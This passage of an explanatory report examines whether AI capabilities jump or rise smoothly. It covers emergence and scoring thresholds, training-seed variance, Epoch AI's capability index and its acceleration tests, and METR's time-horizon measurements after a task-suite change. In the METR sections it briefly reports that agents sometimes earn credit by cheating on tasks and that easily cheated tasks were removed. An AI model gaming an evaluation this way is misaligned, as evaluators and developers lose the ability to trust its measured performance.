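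Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a fixed cut-off, the same networks appeared to gain the ability suddenly. Their conclusion was more careful than their title, because they wrote that earlier claims of emergence were likely a mirage but did not claim that language models could never have emergent abilities.

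### The scoring rule and the tasks

Schaeffer and colleagues stress that the task and the metric are separate choices. A jump usually depends on both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest version of the argument. In it, a hidden score z = a log s + b rises smoothly with a model's size s, but the benchmark awards a point only if z is above a threshold τ. The reported result therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at a single size.

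That result holds for one question, or for a suite like suite 1, whose questions are all equally hard. On a suite like suite 2, whose questions are evenly spread in difficulty, the total rises gradually even under all-or-nothing scoring. An evaluator can therefore remove the jump by changing the metric or by adding easier and harder questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it holds across different metrics, parts of the data and prompt wordings.

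### Jumps that remain under finer scoring

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. For six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped, they looked at the loss on the correct answers, which can improve even when every answer is wrong. The loss improved as the models grew, even at sizes where they scored no better than chance. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' account, but two details complicate it.

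On the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve bent at about the size where the scores began to rise sharply, so some of the change was visible in a metric without a threshold. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities of right and wrong answers at first rose together. They separated only at a certain size, and then the scores rose. The early improvement may therefore have had little to do with telling right answers from wrong ones. A metric can improve smoothly because it also measures something easier, such as how well a model has learned what kind of answer to expect.

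Wei and colleagues also tried metrics that give partial credit for matching words, and on three tasks the jump appeared under all of them. This is weaker evidence, because a metric that gives partial credit can still change abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues showed by simulation that one of these metrics, ROUGE-L-Sum, falls sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly.

Sometimes exact success is also what people care about. One BIG-bench task asks a model to recover a word from its scrambled letters, and Wei and colleagues considered an exact match the only sensible score. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model for such work needs to know how often the whole answer is right. If that rate goes from 8% to 80%, the model has become useful, however gradually its accuracy per letter improved. Accuracy per letter is more helpful to someone trying to predict the change. Quanta Magazine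 reported that other scientists did not think Schaeffer and colleagues had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

Smooth curves can also be hard to predict. Wei and colleagues saw the loss improve but could not tell from it at what model size the scores would rise. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the standard formulas for loss could not accurately model performance on individual tasks. They instead used model and data size to predict an intermediate measure, then used that measure to predict the task score.

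### Totals are easier to predict than single tasks

Owen measured how much harder it is to predict performance on single tasks than on whole benchmarks. His *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) covered 11 model designs at 36 sizes, with training compute ranging over five orders of magnitude. Overall performance on BIG-bench and MMLU followed a fairly smooth S-curve. The 2024 version reports forecast errors for models with ten times the compute of those used to make the forecasts. The average error was 6 percentage points for the total score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks, and 18 points for single BIG-bench tasks.

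Averaging could explain this difference even if no task improves smoothly. If forecasts for single tasks are typically wrong by 18 points, and the errors are independent, the forecast for the average of nine tasks will be wrong by about 6 points, because some tasks rise earlier than expected and others later, and the errors partly cancel. Owen's result therefore shows that aggregate scores are fairly predictable, but it doesn't show whether individual tasks improve smoothly.

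Some safety planning assumes that overall AI capability improves smoothly. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list "approximate continuity" among the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's strategy. They expect no large jumps in general AI capabilities as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow fairly gradually. This allows developers to test safety methods as capabilities improve, and to plan for the next several increases in scale rather than for arbitrarily capable systems. The assumption does not limit how fast capabilities improve in calendar time, because the inputs themselves might grow very fast.

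Owen's totals support this assumption, but they are less reassuring about any single dangerous ability. A developer who forecasts one ability from smaller models should expect errors closer to 18 points than to 6, so each dangerous ability needs its own tests.

### Training runs that differ only in their random seed

Most of these studies trained one model at each size. Repeating the training with the same data and settings but a different random seed would produce a slightly different model, because the seed sets the initial parameter values and the order of the training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many copies at each size. On some tasks the copies split into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that had not, rather than scattering around an average.

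A made-up example shows the effect on a graph. Suppose that a run scores 90% if it learns a skill and 0% if it doesn't, and that the chance of learning it is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% at five increasing sizes. The average over many runs rises steadily, from 9% to 27, 45, 63 and 81%, but training a single model at each size would not show this. In about 57% of such series, the scores start at 0%, leap once to 90% and stay there. In about 41%, they fall back to 0% at least once. Each leap is real, in that one model has the skill and the one before it lacks it, but the size at which it occurs is largely luck.

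Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in small models trained to add. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied the number of layers (depth) and the number of parallel units in each layer (width), and trained 200 copies at each size. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average result rose more evenly. The share of runs with at least 20% accuracy also grew gradually, except for a sudden rise between two and three layers. In a counting task, the researchers could pick out one seed whose scores jumped with size and another whose scores rose in nearly a straight line, although both had the same data and settings.

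The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is therefore incomplete for these tasks. But the results are also evidence against the idea that an ability appears at one particular large size. No single-layer model, however wide, could count to lengths beyond its training examples, so there was a real threshold. It lay well below the size at which most runs succeeded, and a researcher with one run per size would have placed it too high.

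In the counting task, widening the models lowered average accuracy over part of the range. Successful runs kept improving, but fewer runs succeeded.

To test larger language models without training them from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, reset the last layers to random values and resumed training on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. They used 80 random seeds for the half-billion-parameter version. When MMLU made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near 0%. With 10% MMLU, they split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or more, and above 20% MMLU, all scored around or above 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version already gave consistent scores with 10% MMLU. The loss on MMLU questions also split into groups, but the general training loss did not.

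A model that guesses on MMLU scores 25%, so the copies near 0% were failing to give an answer in the required form. Most of the split was between copies that had learned the format and copies that had not. A suite that used a different method to extract answers might have shown no split. The experiment is therefore less striking than it sounds, but it illustrates how a jump on a benchmark can come from a skill that the benchmark was not built to measure.

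The grammar experiment is harder to explain away. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules equally well. The first rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the second moves the main clause's auxiliary verb. The researchers tested the models on sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", for which only the second rule gives correct English. Models with three layers scored around 70%, using neither rule consistently. With six layers, most copies scored 100% and some scored 0%, so nearly every copy consistently applied one of the two rules.

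Averages sometimes jumped too. When the researchers changed the training sentences instead of the model size, average accuracy on the grammar test jumped from near 0% to about 80% once a tenth of the sentences favoured the correct rule. Gradually changing odds therefore explain only some of the jumps.

### What changes inside the models

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when skills appear during training in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia models, which have saved copies from throughout training, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one test, the model saw the numbers from 1 to 9, then the same list again up to 8, and had to supply the 9. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger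 models learned it earlier on average.

In any one run, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then jumped between two saved copies of the model, which at that stage were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the parts that control which earlier words it draws on. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the gain by copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the model just after the jump into the model just before it. A pass mark cannot have caused the jump, because the probability itself jumped.

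However, these tasks are extremely narrow, and each has only one prompt. The timing varied slightly when the researchers added more prompts, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise somewhat less steeply. In another experiment, a model had to learn 16 separate rules, one for each digit of its output. Its total loss stayed level for long stretches and dropped each time it learned a rule. With thousands of rules, the drops would merge into a smooth curve, as Ganguli and colleagues' weather comparison suggests.

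Evidence of this kind is still rare. Berti and colleagues argue that an ability is most convincingly emergent when researchers can find an internal mechanism that explains it, and that most of Wei's 137 abilities have not been tested this way. The seed experiments also used models far smaller than frontier models, which would cost too much to train many times. No one knows whether copies of a frontier model would split into groups.

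### Size is only part of what changes

A new frontier model usually differs from the last in its training data, training methods and tools as well as its size. Experiments that vary only size cannot show how much these other changes contribute to a jump between two releases, and early results suggest they could contribute a lot. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks on which GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model did not, although it was smaller than both and took less compute to train. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and differences in design may explain this.

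The model size needed for an ability can also fall quickly. In one study, training models to follow written instructions improved their performance on new tasks only at around 68 billion parameters. Soon afterwards, other researchers got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion parameters and a different design. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters that human raters preferred to much larger ones.

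Whether a method helps can also depend on model size. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers beat ordinary prompting only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Someone who had tested it only on smaller models would have dismissed a technique that later proved valuable. Size can also matter where design seemed to be the problem. PaLM, at 540 billion parameters and without a significant change in design, scored above chance on a test of word meanings that GPT-3 had failed. GPT-3's developers had suggested that its design might explain the failure.

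Finally, a jump in performance between model sizes does not establish a jump over time. OpenAI introduced all eight versions of GPT-3 together, so the rise in addition accuracy from 8% to 80% cannot be dated or judged ahead of trend. How sudden it would look in a record of releases depends on how much developers scale up each time. A company that went from 13 to 175 billion parameters in one release would show the whole 72-point gain at once, while one that doubled its model size with each release would spread it over about four releases.

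## Indices that combine many benchmarks

In the experiments on model families, every model took the same test. Publicly released models can seldom be compared this way, because old tests saturate and the newest ones are too hard for old models. To draw a single curve through all these models, researchers have to work out how much harder some tests are than others.

### Joining old tests to new ones

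*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this by applying the item response formula to whole benchmarks. Ho and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the research organisation Epoch AI, collected 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models help little in comparing one benchmark with another.

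The formula has one unknown for each model (its capability) and two for each benchmark (its difficulty and steepness). A computer starts every capability and difficulty at zero and every steepness at one. It adjusts them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so a rising trend in the results does not come from an assumption that models improve.

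A small example shows how the scale continues after a test saturates. Suppose an old test has difficulty 0 and steepness 1. Model A scores 50% on it, so A's capability is 0. Model B scores 88%, so B's capability is 2. B scores 12% on a newer test of the same steepness, so that test's difficulty is 4. Model C scores 98% on the old test and 50% on the new one, so its capability is 4. C is therefore as far above B as B is above A, although neither test separates all three models well.

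In practice the steepness of the new test is also unknown, so at least two models have to take both tests. The later part of the scale depends on these linking models. If B did badly on the new test for a reason unrelated to its general capability, the scale would overestimate both the test's difficulty and C's capability. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near the bottom, where the curve is flat.

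The scores determine only relative positions. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving every steepness, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. The public version of their scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), instead fixes two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

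Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the current ECI also accounts for uncertainty by estimating a range of plausible values for each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness. Epoch AI publishes the average of each model's plausible capability values with a 90% interval. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to qualify for the index.

The same page shows why the steepness of a benchmark matters. WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty on the index, but raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. In a table of ECI scores from Epoch AI, the best model's score rose from 132 in May 2024 to 154 in November 2025, or nearly 15 points a year. At that pace, going from 20% to 80% would take well over two years on WeirdML and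 less than one year on ARC-AGI. Someone looking at the raw scores might call the ARC-AGI rise a jump, although both rises would reflect the same rate of progress on the index.

An index can also compare capability gains that no single benchmark spans. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a gain of about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Many people nevertheless found the second gain less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that it felt smaller because there were many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but they warn that the estimates for early models are unreliable.

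### The choice of benchmarks still matters

The index corrects for how hard and how steep each benchmark is, but not for skills that the benchmarks leave out. Ho and colleagues concede that their capability estimates depend on which benchmarks they include, and that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

To test how much the trend depends on the choice of benchmarks, they repeated the fit 100 times, each time dropping a random part of the set. Across these fits, the best models improved at a median rate of 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on a few unusual tests. But a random selection from a collection weighted towards mathematics is usually weighted the same way, so these results are weak evidence of how the trend would look with a different balance of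 subjects.

The way benchmark makers group their questions also affects the index. If they split one benchmark into two of similar difficulty, its questions count about twice as much, even though the models' answers haven't changed. Ho and colleagues would prefer to use answers to individual questions, but these are not available for many benchmarks.

They also looked for signs that developers had trained their models for particular tests. They compared recent benchmarks on which at least one large developer had published a score with others on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, which is less than three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks produced gaps this large fairly often, so the difference may be due to chance. But with only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

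Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula. On this curve, going from 90% to 95% on a benchmark requires almost four times as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 55%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which treats the two gains as equal, and it fitted the scores about equally well. The data therefore support the general upward trend much better than they support exact comparisons between gains.

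*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much the spacing can change while the ranking stays the same. To study how fast AI is getting cheaper at a given level of quality, Zhu measured quality on a similar scale, fitted to 4,605 scores from 782 models. Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones. Zhu could test nine of these for signs that they work differently for models released in different years, as they would if test questions had leaked into training data, and found such signs in six.

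Removing the six barely changed the ranking of the models, which had a correlation of 0.998 with the original. But when Zhu treated the estimated capabilities as exact, removing them reduced the estimated yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices from 59% to 32%. With the treatment of measurement error that Zhu had chosen in advance, the estimate went from 40% to 29%, a change within the margin of error. A claim about a jump depends on the spacing between scores as well as their order, so two indices that rank the models identically may still give different answers about whether the latest one is far ahead of trend.

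### Looking for an acceleration in simulated data

Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a change of pace by simulating histories of AI in which they knew whether and when progress sped up. In the main example, capability rises steadily until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while benchmarks keep getting harder at the old rate. Each simulated model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The method estimates capabilities from the scores alone, then fits two joined lines to the models that set records, estimating the date of the bend as part of the fit. It reports an acceleration if the second line is sufficiently steeper than the first.

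The method detected the doubling about three months after it began. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Noise had the largest effect. Raising it eightfold made detection take about four times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and the method detected a quadrupling only slightly sooner than a doubling.

Ho and colleagues then tested the method on simulated histories with no acceleration. It falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If a real acceleration occurred in 10 of 100 periods and the method detected all 10, it would, at the average rate, also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so more than three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations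 for further investigation.

Three months is probably close to the best case. The simulated models have a single capability, and their scores follow the same kind of formula that the method uses to interpret them. They also take a random selection of tests, whereas real developers choose many of the tests they report. The simulations covered only lasting accelerations. A single jump would also steepen the second line for a while, so an observer could not tell from an early alarm whether the pace had changed or one model had jumped ahead.

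### The acceleration of 2024

In the real data, the method placed a bend in April 2024. The best models improved by 0.352 units a year before that and 0.689 afterward. The ratio, 1.95, was just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set. When they added the sparse results from before 2023, it fell to about 1.7.

Epoch AI reports a similar result for the ECI, a 90% acceleration in April 2024, and compares it with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. It links both to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to greater use of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful outputs. The dates fit only loosely, since OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, appeared in September 2024, five months after the ECI accelerated.

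ECI scores from before the bend are also much less certain than those from after it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. That 18-point width is equal to more than a year of progress at the later pace. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, is about 7 points wide. The 90% acceleration is based on the ratio between the early and later slopes, so it is a rough figure because the early models are poorly measured.

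Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the finding more thoroughly, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, including straight lines, lines with a bend and exponentials, and checked how well each predicted the next six months of results. It then added one data point at a time and repeated the test.

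The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so the change looks like both a discontinuity and an acceleration. But several other curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch could not settle on a precise rate.

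A single straight line gave the best predictions of WeirdML scores, with no sign of acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on these conditions, which may explain the result. Epoch could also have missed a change, because it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models.

The ECI and METR's time horizon could share the same distortion, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. Developers have put great effort into mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Benchmark makers want tests that separate the newest models, so they tend to write tests of the same skills. Epoch AI tries to choose benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and the last two criteria favour tests of these skills. METR's suite consists mostly of software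 tasks.

Suppose models gain 3 points a year in mathematics and programming and 1 point a year in everything else. If mathematics and programming make up a quarter of the benchmarks before 2024, the average gain is 1.5 points a year. If they make up three-quarters afterwards, the average gain is 2.5 points. Progress appears to have accelerated by 67%, although no skill is improving any faster.

The ECI is less affected by this than a plain average, because it fits old and new benchmarks together. But saturated benchmarks provide little information about recent models, so the newer tests largely determine those models' scores. Ho and colleagues also found that their scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Because the two measures are so closely related, their trends will tend to change slope at the same time, whether the cause lies in the models or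 in the tests.

The shared-distortion argument doesn't explain the whole acceleration, though. A shift between subjects cannot produce the bend in Epoch's mathematics index, which contains only mathematics. Models probably started to improve faster at mathematics problems around 2024, and perhaps at other tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch warns that tasks that can't be checked this way may not have seen the same speed-up. WeirdML offers some support for this, although it is a single test with a short early record.

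Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. But Epoch also fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on these indices, so every subject appears to improve at the same overall pace. The indices can show that one model has jumped ahead in mathematics, but not that mathematics has improved faster than software engineering over several years.

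### Whether one number is enough

A single index is informative only if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, and mostly they do. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula Ho and colleagues used to predict scores explained 81% of the variation on average. Some of the errors were not random. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

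Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum that explains the most of the remaining variation, and so on. Epoch used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It filled in missing scores from the results of similar models, which may make the scores look more alike than they are.

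The first component accounts for about half the variation. It gives positive and fairly even weights to benchmarks of science, mathematics, programming and games, so Epoch interprets it as general capability. The second is much smaller and only borderline significant compared with the components of random data. The rest are consistent with noise.

The second component gives positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and to the hardest part of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI. Epoch named the component "Claudiness". It is statistically weak, but it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on programming and agents. Two models with the same ECI can therefore have quite different strengths, and Epoch acknowledges in its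 FAQ that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

Epoch offers two explanations for the large first component, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". The deep explanation is that a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. The contingent explanation is that models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Scores would rise together in either case, so we can't tell from the correlations alone which explanation is right.

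Claudiness slightly favours the second explanation, since Anthropic's success with programming agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch gives more weight to developers' heavy investment in specialised training data for particular industries. But developers might invest in such data even if training on one task helped a great deal with others. A better test would be a benchmark of an unusual skill that developers had not trained for. However, outsiders cannot be sure which skills are unusual, because they do not know what is in the training data.

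If a single ability lies behind the scores, a breakthrough in it should lift most benchmarks at once and soon improve performance on less-measured tasks too. If developers improve many abilities separately, a breakthrough in one will hardly move the index. With 40 equally weighted benchmarks, a leap of 40 points on one of them raises the average by one point. The index would then look smooth because it averages many separate improvements, and models could lag far behind on tasks that developers had not trained them for.

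Zhu could not determine how many dimensions the data contain. The 782 models have scores for less than 8% of the possible pairings with 64 benchmarks, and the scale's errors overlap too rarely to reveal a pattern. The linking benchmarks mostly rank models similarly. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and older knowledge tests agree least, which suggests that they may measure partly different abilities.

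Zhu also found that capability estimates were more precise for more capable models, despite expecting saturation to make the best models the hardest to place. The typical error was 0.187 for the least capable fifth of models and 0.084 for the most capable fifth, because developers and testers run leading models on more benchmarks. Accounting for the number of scores per model raised the share of the variation in precision that Zhu could explain from 13% to 69%. An index can therefore place a leading new model fairly precisely while the earlier trend, from which any jump is measured, remains much less certain. Running old models on more benchmarks might help as much as testing the new one again.

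### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Researchers can decide in advance which abilities matter, instead of inferring abilities from scores. The ADeLe Team, led by Lexin Zhou, published such a method in *Nature* in 2026. They define 18 abilities, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences. For each ability, they worked with experts to develop a written scale that describes how much of it a task may demand.

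The researchers first rate every task on all 18 scales. They then record how often a model succeeds at each level of each demand, which gives a profile of its abilities. To predict whether the model will solve a new task, they compare the task's demands with that profile. For example, a model may handle difficult reasoning but fail a task that also requires specialised chemistry.

The team argues that statistical methods such as Epoch's cannot detect an ability that all the models in a sample have, or that none has, because it causes no differences in their scores. The results also depend on which models and tests are in the sample. One earlier study of language models found three underlying abilities and another found one, while Epoch found two. If such an analysis does not find an ability, that is therefore weak evidence that no future model will have it. This matters if a jump consists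 of a new ability rather than more of an old one.

The team also used its task ratings to compare the abilities each benchmark's makers claimed to measure with those the tasks demanded. Of the 14 benchmarks compared, the science benchmark SciBench had the highest match, at 40%, and nine had a match of zero. An index that sorts benchmarks by name or stated purpose could therefore measure a very different mix of skills from the one its makers intended.

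The team tested the predictions on 15 models from three families, the newest of which date from around the start of 2025. They measured accuracy by pairing a task that a model solved with one that it failed, and counting how often the method had given the solved task the higher predicted chance of success. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Depending on the model, the method was right 78% to 88% of the time on new questions from kinds of task it had already been given, and 73% to 85% of the time on kinds it had not. Average accuracy fell only from 82% to 80% on the unfamiliar kinds.

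This is encouraging for predicting success on less-measured tasks, but it is evidence only that the method can predict which tasks a model will find easier, not how many it will solve. If a model solved twice as many tasks as expected, the method could still rank the tasks correctly and get the same accuracy figure. To detect early generalisation, researchers would also have to check whether the predicted success rates were correct. The team says the method needs updating for the more powerful models and agents that have appeared since its first version in March 2025.

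## What happened when METR changed its tasks

Epoch AI's index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores on it. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human professional, so an eight-hour task counts as harder than a ten-minute one. This expresses capability in units of time, which are easy to understand. It should also make the result depend less on the mix of tasks. If a suite gains a hundred long tasks, a model's percentage score falls, but the task length at which it succeeds half the time should not change. In January 2026, METR changed its suite and remeasured some of the same models, which makes it possible to check this.

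### From human working times to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours.

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the lengths of the successful attempts, so if one took an hour and another took four, the human time is two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

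An AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and reviewers look for runs in which it earned credit by cheating. For each model, METR fits the curve

success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log h − log t)))

where t is the human time, h is the model's time horizon and a is the steepness. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty, so the predicted success rate is 50% when t equals h. Tasks from a large family of similar ones, such as making crosswords of different sizes, each count for less.

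Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon should therefore succeed about 80% of the time at 12-minute tasks and about 20% of the time at five-hour ones. These rates are averages over tasks, and a model may be much more consistent on any one task. For example, METR reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

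Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which was about seven months for 2019 to 2025. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, which METR found fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. The choice is less clear with newer data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) found that four reasonable trend shapes fitted about equally well. Their curves are similar over the past data but lead to very different forecasts, so the same new model could be ahead of one trend and behind another.

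### The same models on a different suite

*Time Horizon 1.1* describes how METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the instructions or human completion times of 53 others. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that a model could easily cheat on. About two-thirds of the tasks in the new suite came from the old one, including 102 that were unchanged.

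METR measured 14 of its 33 models again. The horizons of six of them, in minutes, were:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates fell for the weaker models and rose for the stronger ones, so the trend became steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which means doublings come 26% more often. METR describes progress as 20% more rapid, but the 20% figure is the reduction in the doubling time.

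The effect on individual steps between models was larger. On the old suite, GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4, or four doublings in 21 months. On the new suite, it was 59 times that of the same model, or nearly six doublings. The gain between the two versions of GPT-4 almost disappeared on the new suite.

Opus 4.5 looked like a small jump in the figures published in December, which used the old tasks, and like a small slowdown in January's, which used the new ones. It came out 109 days after GPT-5. On the old suite, its horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's, which is about 176 days of progress at that suite's pace since 2023, so it was about two months ahead of trend. On the new suite, its horizon was 1.5 times as long, which is 76 days of progress at the new pace, so it was a month behind. The margins of error are much wider than either gap, and the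 comparison leaves out GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out between the two models and which METR had not yet remeasured.

The new suite also made recent progress look more like an acceleration. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on it, so the trend since 2019 combines those models' horizons on the old suite with later models' horizons on the new one. That combined trend still has a doubling time of 196 days. Growth since 2023 was 19% faster than the long-run rate on the old suite, and is 50% faster on the new one. The acceleration appears just where the data switch from the old suite to the new one, and it would be smaller if the early models' horizons had also fallen on the new tasks, as GPT-4's did.

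METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. The time a task takes humans is only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI. Strong models would score higher if the added long tasks were easier for AI than older tasks of the same length, and weak models would score lower if the changes made the short tasks harder. METR considers the new suite better overall and accepts that it measures something slightly different.

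It also points out that the new doubling time lies within the old one's 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This offers limited reassurance. The new figure is less than two days above the lower end of that interval, and the old figure of 165 days falls just outside the new interval of 107 to 161 days. As METR acknowledges, such intervals show how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. These two suites overlap heavily, and replacing only part of a suite should usually change the result much less.

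### How much of the change came from software

METR changed its testing software at the same time, as the Swedish chess testers had changed their computers. It moved from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. This software gives a model its tools and manages its attempts, so it can affect the results. Unlike the chess testers, METR ran three models on both suites with both kinds of software. Their horizons, in minutes, were:

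| Model | Old suite, Vivaria | Old suite, Inspect | New suite, Vivaria | New suite, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the old suite, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, METR's old software, than with Inspect, its replacement, but the choice of software made almost no difference on the new suite. Changing the tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% with Vivaria and 53% with Inspect, and lowered GPT-4o's with both, so the change favoured stronger models whichever software METR used. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 gives further evidence. METR ran it on the new tasks with Vivaria before the model was withdrawn, so the new software cannot explain the 35% fall in its horizon.

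Chance also affects the measured horizons. In a separate check on the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect, although its task scores did not differ significantly between the two. Score differences too small to distinguish from noise can therefore raise a horizon by a third. GPT-5 was not part of the software comparison, and some of its 55% rise may be noise of this kind. METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and random variation, and a relatively small share to the software. The three models in the table support this.

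### Running out of long tasks

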